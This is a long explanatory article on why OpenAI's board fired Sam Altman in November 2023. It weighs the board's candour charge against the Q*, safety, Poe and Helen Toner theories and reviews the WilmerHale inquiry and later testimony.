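# Why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023: the competing explanations

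## The firing, the five days that followed and what the board said

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The directors gave no example. Over the next five days, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

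People still disagree about why the directors fired Altman. Some have pointed to a frightening research result, others to a quarrel over safety, a commercial conflict of interest or a struggle for control of the board. Any explanation has to be consistent with who held power at OpenAI, what the board put in writing, and what board members and company executives told staff that week.

### Who controlled OpenAI

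OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its backers had pledged $1 billion, and it expected to spend very little of that for years. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* recounts that this proved naive, because advanced AI needed enormous computing power and nonprofits struggle to raise the money to pay for it. So in March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take investment.

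The nonprofit kept control of the company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees also signed papers that warned them, in a big purple box at the front, that the company's obligation to its Charter (OpenAI's published statement of principles) came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

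The Charter states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put another party's interests ahead of one's own. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that the directors still owed the ordinary duties of people who run a nonprofit corporation, including loyalty to it. None of these duties were owed to shareholders, so a director who believed that a popular chief executive was endangering the mission was supposed to act on that belief, whatever the effect on the value of anyone's stake. Investors had no say in governance, Fortune (2023) noted, and so could not vote the directors out as shareholders of a normal company might. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat.

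In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of the independent directors held equity in OpenAI.

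Earlier in 2023 the board had nine members. Two venture capitalists, Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, and a former Republican congressman, Will Hurd, left that year, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's copy of *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, and nobody replaced them. Their departures reduced the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four. Sutskever and the three independent directors cast those four votes against Altman. On the larger board, they would also have needed the support of Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. The bylaws allowed a majority to remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

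The seats seem to have stayed empty because the directors could not agree on who should fill them. Within days of the firing, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison drew attention to New York Times reporting on this. In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, he called it the first he had seen with even a glimmer of an explanation. The newspaper reported that the directors had been fighting for more than a year. Three people also told it that a group of researchers had gone to the board in 2021 to try to push Altman out, and had left after failing. One of those researchers, a senior scientist, went on to form the rival company Anthropic.

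The four votes that removed Altman would no longer be enough to fire OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and its new bylaws require two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors to vote for firing the chief executive, according to a court document that Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) summarised.

### The statement of 17 November

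Altman got the news on a video call. According to a post by Brockman that night, quoted in Fortune (2023), Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday evening to ask for a talk at noon on Friday. When Altman joined, the whole board was there except Brockman. Sutskever told him, Brockman wrote, that the board was firing him and would announce it very soon. Microsoft learned of the firing one minute before the public did, according to a New York Times report carried in the Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023). Other investors found out from social media.

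In a short announcement that is still on its website, OpenAI (2023) said the board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". It said the board no longer had confidence in him as leader.

The word "consistently" implies a habit rather than a single lapse. The directors said Altman had misled them, but did not accuse him of misleading investors, customers or the public. This mattered because the board's job was to supervise him, and directors who do not work at a company know mostly what its chief executive tells them. They cannot supervise him if they cannot rely on what he says.

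In their statement, the directors did not say what Altman had been less than candid about, or cite a date or document. They did not make clear whether they thought he had lied to them or withheld information. They also did not describe the review process or say how long it had lasted. Although most of the statement is about OpenAI's mission, they did not allege that Altman had put anyone at risk.

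The board thanked Altman for his contributions, but directors rarely accuse a departing chief executive in public. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) observed that executives normally leave with faint praise or a line about spending time with the family, and that many observers assumed there had to be a bigger reason for firing Altman. Much of the later speculation rests on this inference, which is natural but weak, because directors might write bluntly either to hide a scandal or because they mean what they wrote and have little practice writing such statements.

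### From Friday to Wednesday

The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He quit within hours, and three senior researchers then quit too.

OpenAI's executives pressed the directors through the weekend to explain the firing and at one point gave them a thirty-minute ultimatum, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. By Sunday Altman was back in the building to negotiate, wearing a visitor's badge. Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, whom the board had called "uniquely qualified" two days before, was planning to rehire him and Brockman. The directors refused, and on Sunday night they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief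 executive in three days. Microsoft said it would hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to join them.

At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, Murati recalled realising that the board's decision might be catastrophic for OpenAI. She said the company would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly to bring Altman back (reported by the Chinese news site iFeng in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026). Her account gives a reason for reversing the firing but does not settle whether the board had been right about Altman.

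On Monday, staff signed a letter telling the directors that they were incapable of overseeing OpenAI and threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. The number of signatures rose from around 500 to 747 out of 770 employees by the evening, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman's ousting* (2023); other reports put it at 745. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the letter in full. Two of the staff's complaints bear on the reasons for the firing. They wrote that the board had "never provided any written evidence" despite many requests for specific facts, and that directors had told the leadership team that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent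 with the mission".

The second remark enraged people, though it was close to a statement of the rules in the 2019 papers. The letter shows that the board had failed to convince almost anyone who worked at OpenAI. Commentators have often treated it as a verdict on Altman as well, but the people who signed it had not seen the board's evidence, as they complained, so they could not judge whether he had misled the directors. They also had money at stake. The Information reported that the firing had put at risk a share sale valuing OpenAI at $86 billion.

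Sutskever was among those who signed. He had told Altman on Friday that he was fired; on Monday he posted, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company. Colleagues had pressured him all weekend, according to The Irish Times' sources. He apologized in the post for the harm, but he did not retract the charge that Altman had not been candid or mention the 52-page memo on Altman's conduct that he had sent the independent directors before the vote. He did not explain why he had changed sides until later, under oath.

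That left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner against the staff, the investors and Microsoft. Some of the venture capital firms were exploring legal action to force the board to give way. The two sides settled late on Tuesday, and early on Wednesday 22 November OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" (Fortune, 2023). Altman would return as chief executive under a new initial board: Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman returned to the company without regaining their board seats, Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer, and the new directors agreed to oversee an independent review, as Altman and Taylor told staff when the deal was final.

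The outcome was a compromise, and neither side's story fully explains it. D'Angelo, one of the accusers, stayed on the new board, which is odd if that board thought the accusation baseless. He is still a director, on the board of the foundation that now controls the company. It is also hard to see why the old board kept quiet while it was losing if it had proof of something terrible.

### What staff heard about the reasons

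Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, was the first to try to explain the firing, in a memo to employees on Saturday that Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) published in full. He wrote that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and attributed it to a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

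Lightcap wrote "definitively" and had spoken to the directors several times since the announcement, but he was not a director himself. He said the firing had surprised management, and he was writing to calm frightened staff and, presumably, to reassure customers who might read the memo in the press. His wording also softened the board's charge, because a breakdown in communication can be everyone's fault and the board had blamed only Altman. The memo is some evidence against theories of embezzlement or a data breach, since the directors would have had good reason to mention either to him as chief operating officer. It is weaker evidence about whether Altman had been honest with them.

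On Sunday night the directors sent staff a memo that all four had signed. They wrote that Altman's behaviour and "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, and that removing him was the "only path" to defend the mission. The memo was firmer than Friday's statement but added little information, and again cited no incident.

Shear went further a few hours later, at one in the morning, in a long post about taking the job, reproduced in Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023). He wrote that he had checked with the directors before accepting, and that they had not fired Altman over any "specific disagreement on safety". He said their reasons were "completely different", and that he would not have taken the job without their support for selling OpenAI's models. He also thought the directors had handled the removal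 "very badly", and he promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days.

Some readers seized on the word "specific", since Shear could have written that safety played no part at all. The word does leave room for a board that had no particular safety dispute with Altman but worried that it could not trust him on safety in general. But "completely different" counts against that reading, and Shear, writing at that hour after a day of meetings, may not have weighed each adjective. He had also argued publicly for slowing down AI development, so he had good reason to reassure staff and customers that he had not come to shut the business down. His denial is second-hand, but it is still better evidence than most of what was circulating, because he had asked the directors directly. He did not say what the real reason was, and someone asked him in one of the first replies on the archived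 copy of the post (Shear, 2023).

Business Insider, citing unnamed sources, reported that Sutskever relayed two examples to employees: that Altman had given two people at OpenAI the same project, and that he had given two board members different opinions of the same employee. The first sounds like ordinary bad management, or even a deliberate way of getting two attempts at a problem. The second is more serious than it looks, because a chief executive who tells directors different things makes it hard for them to act together. But both seemed absurdly small to employees next to the possible collapse of an $80 billion company, and those who heard them tended to conclude that the board was either foolish or holding something back.

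On the Tuesday after the firing, a person familiar with the board's thinking gave Axios a third possible explanation. A majority of the directors had gradually come to feel that they could not trust Altman to be fully candid, and without that trust they did not believe they could do their main job, the safe development of increasingly capable technology. The person said that no single incident or great leap in AI capability had prompted the firing. The directors had expected a campaign against them from outside the company, the person said, but had not foreseen that almost all the staff would object.

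The source was anonymous and plainly on the board's side, but the account fits everything the directors had signed. It also makes Lightcap's and Shear's denials easier to accept, since a board could lose trust in a chief executive without any financial crime or particular safety dispute. And it explains why the examples sounded so unconvincing. Many small episodes are persuasive only when they are presented together, with dates and documents, and the directors would not do that, even for their own executives.

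A week after Altman's return, people familiar with the matter told Semafor that the lack of detail about his firing was still unnerving some employees, some of whom had kept looking for jobs at rival companies even after it was clear he would be back. In December, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that the board was still declining to elaborate, citing the independent review, while people close to the directors described months of worry about Altman's "strategic maneuvering" and his lack of transparency with the board.

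## The theories of the first weeks: Q*, safety, Poe and Helen Toner's paper

While the directors kept quiet, journalists, investors and people online proposed their own explanations. Four got most of the attention: that OpenAI's researchers had discovered something frightening, that the directors wanted the company to slow down, that one director was protecting his own business, and that Altman had tried to force Helen Toner off the board. The theory about Toner has held up best, though people close to the board have said it explains only part of the decision.

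### The letter about Q*

The Q* theory comes from a single news story, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), published the week Altman returned. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that several staff researchers had written to the board before the firing, warning of a discovery they said could threaten humanity. The story linked the letter to Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a project that had produced a model able to solve certain mathematical problems given enough computing power.

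Q* could do mathematics only at the level of grade-school students, but even this could be cause for concern. Language models in 2023 worked by predicting a likely next word and could give quite different answers to the same question, whereas a mathematical problem has one right answer. A model that solved such problems reliably might be reasoning in a more general way, and researchers hoped this ability would carry over to scientific work. One of the sources said some people at OpenAI saw Q* as a possible breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks.

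The Q* theory seemed to fit a remark Altman had made at a summit in San Francisco the day before the firing. He said he had been in the room within "the last couple weeks" when OpenAI pushed forward "the frontier of discovery". After the Reuters story, readers could conclude that he meant Q*, that the directors had heard about it from a letter and not from him, and that this was what they meant by a lack of candour.

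Reuters had claimed less than that. Its reporters had not seen the letter, could not verify what Q* could do, and got no reply from the staff who had supposedly written it. Their sources described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances, including worries about commercialising advances before understanding the consequences. One source also said Murati had acknowledged the project and the letter in a message to staff, but an OpenAI spokesperson said the message had only alerted staff to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

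A person familiar with the matter soon told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing, as 9to5Mac noted. The newsletter Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* carried a similar denial a few days later. Two people familiar with the board's thinking went further, telling The Messenger it was not clear that anyone had ever written a letter, according to a story excerpted in AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023).

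These sources were anonymous, like those Reuters had used, and the three outlets may have been talking to the same few people. Platformer's denial covered only "formal communication" about Q*, so a worried researcher could still have spoken to a director in private.

Even if there was a letter, the theory fits the board's charge badly. For Q* to explain a lack of candour, Altman would have had to hide it from the board. But Sutskever, the chief scientist, sat on the board and would hardly have needed a letter to learn about an important result in OpenAI's own research. No director has since publicly named Q* as a cause, though Toner, McCauley and Sutskever have all testified about the firing.

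### Safety and effective altruism

Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' beliefs. He wrote that their "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have delayed the benefits of AI (quoted in Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Many believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

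The suspicion had some basis. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with close ties to effective altruism. Sutskever had formed a team in July to control future "super intelligent" AI, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). OpenAI's executives were also uneasy about the connection. According to The Wall Street Journal, two days before the firing they discussed how the press kept painting the company as a group of effective altruists, in a Slack channel that included Sutskever. One senior executive wrote that OpenAI needed more independence from the movement.

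The theory is right only if the directors wanted OpenAI to build more slowly and used the complaint about candour as a cover. Toner rejected this in December 2023. She told the Wall Street Journal, as Robison recounted, that the firing was about a lack of trust and not AI safety, and she wrote on X that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

She had reason to deny it, because Khosla's version made the directors look like zealots. But she would also have had reason to admit to a safety motive. Many people outside OpenAI would have sympathised with directors who had given up their seats to prevent a disaster, and very few were impressed by the reason the board gave. Shear, after asking the directors, had also denied that the firing was over a specific safety dispute, and the WilmerHale review later found that concerns about product safety and the pace of development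 had not led to the decision.

Much of the confusion comes from treating disagreements about how fast to build AI and complaints about honesty as the same thing. If a chief executive wants to release a model in November and a director would rather wait until spring, they can argue about it honestly, and the board can order a delay. But the board can't make that decision sensibly if the chief executive gives it a false account of which checks the model has been through. A complaint about that false account is a complaint about honesty, even though its subject is safety. The Sutskever memo contained a similar allegation, about the review of a new model before release.

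At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, McCauley connected safety with the board's concerns about Altman's honesty. She described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit company at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). On this account, the directors cared so much about Altman's honesty partly because they thought the technology was dangerous. This does not mean they would have removed an equally ambitious chief executive whom they trusted.

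Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 that, over the weekend after the firing, the board discussed a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. He said he was "very unhappy" about it and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that Anthropic had raised. This testimony gives the effective altruism theory some support because it suggests where the directors' sympathies lay. But it is weak evidence of what they wanted before the firing, because they considered the merger afterwards, while the company was in crisis.

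### D'Angelo and Poe

D'Angelo's company, Quora, operates Poe, an app that lets people use chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, and build their own. On 6 November 2023 OpenAI launched custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users could set up for a particular purpose without writing code. Custom GPTs overlapped with Poe, and eleven days after the launch D'Angelo voted to remove Altman. People on social media suggested that he had acted to protect Poe, or in revenge for not being warned about a competitor.

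D'Angelo's conflict of interest was real. Reid Hoffman had left the board earlier in 2023 over conflicts involving his AI investments, and someone could reasonably have asked why D'Angelo's position was any different. But the conflict doesn't show that it influenced his vote, and there has never been much evidence for the theory beyond the timing.

The Poe theory also requires a strange plan. D'Angelo had only one of the four votes needed, so he would have had to persuade three people who had no stake in Poe. If they already wanted Altman out for their own reasons, Poe explains very little. Firing Altman would not have withdrawn custom GPTs from sale. Poe also offered its customers OpenAI's models, so a collapse at OpenAI would have damaged Poe.

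The dates are also less suggestive than they look. The directors had begun discussing Altman's removal earlier in the fall, one person told Bloomberg News. In a deposition played to the *Musk v. Altman* jury, Toner said the discussion started when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman, according to live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. D'Angelo was involved, since Sutskever thought D'Angelo had most likely asked for screenshots to support the complaints, but he seems to have joined a discussion that was already under way.

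People who reject the Poe theory often point out that D'Angelo kept his seat. This is good evidence, but a little weaker than it looks, because Altman's side did not volunteer to keep him. Platformer reported that Altman's team had originally demanded that every director resign, and that the old board won D'Angelo's place as a concession by holding out for a few days. A person told Bloomberg News that the outgoing directors wanted someone to stay who would remember what had happened. Still, Altman was willing to return under a board that included D'Angelo, even though nearly all the staff and Microsoft were behind him. If Altman had evidence that a competitor had fired him for commercial gain, he had good reason to use it then.

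### Toner's paper and the attempt to remove her

In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Toner worked, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she co-wrote. *Decoding Intentions* is mostly about governments, and examines how states and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. It proposes "costly signals", which are statements or actions that would hurt the sender if it failed to follow through. For example, a government might publicly commit to testing its models, so that backing out would embarrass it. According to CSET's summary, two of the three case studies deal with military AI and with governments' promises to build AI on democratic values, and the third covers private companies and their language models.

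That third study compared OpenAI with Anthropic and credited both with going beyond public statements. OpenAI had published a "system card", a document describing GPT-4's risks and testing, and Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similar product. The paper presented Anthropic's delay as the more convincing signal because the company had given up possible revenue. By waiting, Anthropic had shown that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have spurred. The paper also discussed the "race to the bottom" on safety that ChatGPT might have set off, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* noted.

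Altman objected, partly because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, was investigating OpenAI, a person familiar with the events told Bloomberg News. Officials who saw a director criticising the company might suspect deeper problems. This was a reasonable worry. Toner emailed the other directors about the paper and offered to answer questions. According to the Wall Street Journal, she told the board that she had written for an academic audience and wished she had phrased things better.

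Altman then spoke to other directors individually about Toner's position. The serious allegation, made by several people to Bloomberg News, is that in some of these conversations he misrepresented what the others thought, suggesting that they agreed she should resign. One source said Altman had told some directors that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go". McCauley disputed that description of her views. The sources said the directors saw this as part of a pattern of manipulation.

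An OpenAI spokesperson said the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations". A person familiar with Altman's perspective told the New Yorker that Altman acknowledged having been "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed, but had not attempted to manipulate the board. People familiar with the situation told Bloomberg News that Altman offered during the negotiations over his return to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. The directors worried that an apology for one incident would make it sound like the only reason for the firing, when they believed the problems went deeper.

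If that report is accurate, it comes close to an admission, although Altman was trying to get his job back and might have apologized without believing he had done anything wrong. The evidence for the underlying charge has since become stronger. In 2024 Toner said under her own name that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board after the paper came out, according to Fortune (2024). But she was his target, and no recording of the conversations has surfaced. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, also concluded that Altman had lied about what directors had said in order to force one out, but he relied on other people's reports and had no inside knowledge.

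Sutskever's deposition partly supports Altman. OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether it had been appropriate for a director to publish such a paper, and he answered that it was "not far from obviously inappropriate". He could not recall what the paper had criticised, only that it praised Anthropic. He and Altman had discussed asking Toner to leave, and he testified that "at least at one point, I expressed support". Altman's claim that other directors wanted her out was therefore true of at least one of them. Wanting her gone was also not in itself a sign of bad faith, since Sutskever had wanted it too and later voted to fire Altman. The dispute is over whether Altman invented McCauley's agreement.

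Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thought Toner's academic paper, which hardly anyone had read, mattered as a pretext for removing her from the board. In a comment that Willison (2023) reposted on the day Altman's return became public, Gwern argued that the directors were deadlocked over the empty seats, so the loss of one director could tip the balance. If Toner left, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three of the five votes. They could then fill her seat, and later others, with sympathetic directors until Altman had "a full, perpetual board majority" on the only body that could dismiss him. Gwern thought everyone involved understood this.

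A false report of McCauley's opinion could have been useful to Altman. With Brockman and Sutskever on his side, he was one vote short of removing Toner. D'Angelo might have been more willing to agree, or Toner to resign, if they believed that McCauley had already made up her mind.

Gwern's argument is persuasive about what was at stake, but it depends on Sutskever voting with Altman after Toner's removal. By his own account, Sutskever had long wanted a new chief executive, so removing Toner might not have given Altman a majority. The argument also doesn't establish Altman's intent, because he would have tried to remove Toner whether he was planning to take over the board or was simply angry about her paper.

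This is the only one of the four theories in which Altman's alleged misconduct was a lack of candour with directors, which is what the board's statement accused him of. But this was a single episode, and the board had alleged a habit. Two people familiar with the discussions told TIME (2023) that the episode had not spurred the decision to fire Altman, but was representative of how he undermined good governance. Robertson and colleagues reported that Toner testified similarly in *Musk v. Altman*, attributing the firing to a "pattern of behavior" and not to any one action.

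### Betting on the reason

Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions and read the prices as probabilities, also bet on why Altman had been fired. The market attracted about 1.7 million in the site's currency. *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), a forecasting column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, used it as an example of how such markets go wrong.

The market's creator had let users add answers. Users often added one without checking whether it already existed, or one that barely differed from an existing answer, such as "for being dishonest" next to "for being manipulative". The creator also promised to count every true answer as correct, which rewarded vague answers because they are harder to prove wrong. One user entered the board's own phrase about Altman's candour, and the creator disqualified it.

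By early December the market had settled down. Apart from "we won't know", all of the top five answers were roughly the same, that the board thought Altman was manipulating its members to get rid of Toner. In a second market, which had a fixed list of mutually exclusive answers, traders with strong positions also thought the attempt to oust a director was a likelier reason than the discovery of AGI. In another, traders seemed to think that Q* existed but was not a breakthrough and had played no part in the firing.

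The second market let its creator split the credit between causes, such as 90% to one and 10% to another, which suits a decision that four people may have made for different reasons. But with a fixed list of explanations, if the true one emerges later and is not on the list, everything ends up under "Other" and the prices become useless.

Settling a question about the directors' motives requires someone to judge what was in their minds, whereas anyone can look up who won an election. The directors were not talking, so traders mostly relied on the same leaks as everyone else. Their confidence in the Toner story rose after newspapers and magazines had reported it, so the prices are better read as a measure of how convincing traders found those reports than as separate evidence that they were true.

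## The 2024 WilmerHale review and the former directors' account

The deal that brought Altman back included a promise of an independent review, so someone outside the dispute might still explain the firing. The law firm WilmerHale finished the review in March 2024. OpenAI published a summary confirming that the old directors had lost trust in Altman, but it gave no examples of what he had done to lose it. Toner gave some examples in an interview that May, and OpenAI's new directors responded publicly.

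### What WilmerHale found

Taylor and Summers, two of the new board's three directors, oversaw the review as a special committee. They interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, according to an update Taylor added to his and Altman's message to staff. The committee hired the firm on 8 December 2023. OpenAI said in its summary that WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, its advisers and OpenAI's executives.

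WilmerHale concluded that a "breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman had led to the firing. It also found that the board's announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". In that announcement, the directors had accused Altman of not being consistently candid, so WilmerHale was confirming that they had given their real reason. The accusation could still have been wrong, and OpenAI did not say whether WilmerHale thought it was.

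The lawyers also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. Lightcap had told staff much the same the day after the firing. WilmerHale's finding is about the directors' motives, and does not mean that the firm inspected OpenAI's safety practices and approved of them.

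WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors carried out the firing. It found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. They had believed that removing him would ease internal management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company. Taylor was kinder to them on a call with reporters. He said WilmerHale had "concluded the board acted in good faith", as quoted in OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), though the words "good faith" do not appear in the published summary.

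### "Did not mandate removal"

Finally, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" to fire Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". In other words, the directors were free to fire him or keep him. Conduct would presumably mandate removal only if directors would fail in their own duties by leaving the person in charge, and boards dismiss chief executives for much less than that.

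WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" does not establish whether he lied to the board, because OpenAI never explained what standard the lawyers used. They could have decided that Altman misled directors several times but that a reasonable board might still have kept him, perhaps with a warning, or that he misled nobody and the directors had misread him.

OpenAI's silence on whether Altman had been candid counts slightly against him. If the lawyers had found that he was, the company would have had an obvious reason to say so, since dishonesty was the whole case against him. But clearing him explicitly would have meant saying publicly that D'Angelo, who was still a director, had fired him without good reason. Taylor and Summers may have preferred wording that both sides could accept.

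The board expressed "full confidence" in Altman and gave him back his seat. It also elected three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Entertainment; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. It strengthened OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Both changes would have helped with complaints that Toner made public two months later, though companies often adopt such measures after a crisis, regardless of its cause.

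### No written report

In March 2024, reporters assumed that OpenAI was keeping a full report private. OODAloop wrote that the lawyers had submitted their report that day. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that WilmerHale had delivered its findings only in oral briefings. In an interview with The Verge, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth* (2026), Farrow said that the public got only an 800-word press release. He contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, two companies brought down by accounting fraud, which produced published reports hundreds of pages long. Many of the legal experts he consulted found the lack of a written report extraordinary.

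There may have been an ordinary legal reason for not producing a written report. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, was examining Altman's internal communications to see whether OpenAI had misled investors. Regulators and people who sue a company can often obtain its documents, so lawyers sometimes avoid creating them. But without a written report, nobody who missed the briefings can check OpenAI's summary against what the lawyers found.

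Altman and others disagree about who received the briefings. He told the New Yorker he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received them. A person with direct knowledge of the situation called this "an absolute, outright lie", in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16* (2026). Farrow thought Altman's statement was untrue but accepted that someone might have misinformed him. OpenAI's summary mentions briefings only to the special committee, Taylor and Summers, so it does not resolve the disagreement. Some directors told the New Yorker that the doubts about the review could lead to "a need for another investigation".

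A related complaint is that WilmerHale looked into too little. Mowshowitz read the New Yorker article as describing an inquiry that had shrunk to a search for possible crimes, and he called the investigation "mostly fake". OpenAI, by contrast, said the lawyers had evaluated the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, as well as others they found themselves. Mowshowitz's verdict seems too strong for an inquiry that reviewed 30,000 documents and produced findings partly favourable to the people who had fired Altman. But however thorough the investigation was, its summary was very uninformative.

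Farrow also questioned the committee's independence, describing Taylor and Summers as directors Altman had helped install. Taylor and Summers have said that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve. Both descriptions are probably fair, since Altman's side and the old board had negotiated who would join the new board.

### Toner's interview

Toner said little in public during the review. In an interview released on 28 May 2024 by the podcast The TED AI Show, she said Altman had for years made it hard for the board to do its job by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases" lying outright. She said she could not share every example.

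Toner's best-known example was ChatGPT. She said Altman did not tell the board in advance about its November 2022 release, and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". The omission sounds worse now that ChatGPT is so well known, since hardly anyone at the time expected a large release. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that it had been a "research project" built on an existing model, but they did not dispute that Altman failed to tell her. The release was also a year old by the time of the firing, and Toner accused Altman here of saying nothing, which is less serious than saying something false. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all directors and worked at OpenAI, so by "the board" Toner must have meant the members who relied on management for their information.

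The example about the OpenAI Startup Fund is harder to dismiss. The fund invested in young AI companies and carried OpenAI's name, but Altman legally owned it. Toner said he had not told the board that he owned it, "even though he constantly was claiming to be an independent board member" with no financial interest in the company.

OpenAI responded that Altman had "no personal investment or financial interest" in the fund, according to *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*, a 2024 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. The company had said in February 2024 that it put the fund in his name temporarily, to get it started quickly. It removed him as owner that year. If this is right, Altman owned the fund only on paper and stood to gain nothing from it, so his claim to have no financial interest could have been true. A participant in the forum discussion suspected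 that the fund's real purpose was to tie Altman's fortunes to OpenAI's, but offered no evidence that he had profited.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't answer Toner's complaint, though, because the complaint was about disclosure. A director can't judge whether an arrangement is harmless unless she knows it exists. The old board seems to have taken the issue seriously before the firing. *An OA update*, a commentary written as the WilmerHale review was ending, cites a New York Times report that the directors had confronted Altman over his ownership of the fund. So Toner probably didn't come up with the complaint afterwards to justify herself.

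She also said that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, and that the directors therefore could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change. This was potentially the most serious of her examples but also the vaguest, since she named no process, date or model. In his reply to the podcast, Taylor repeated WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety had not caused the firing. That finding doesn't contradict her, because her complaint was about Altman's honesty.

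The New Yorker later reported an episode of roughly this kind. Microsoft had launched an early ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety review, and an employee asked McCauley, as she was leaving a board meeting, whether she knew about "the breach". According to the passage Mowshowitz quoted, Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. This is another omission, so it supports Toner's account of a board badly informed about safety more than her specific charge of inaccurate statements. On that charge, Farrow said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* (2026) that people had accused Altman of deceiving some directors and executives about a product's safety testing requirements.

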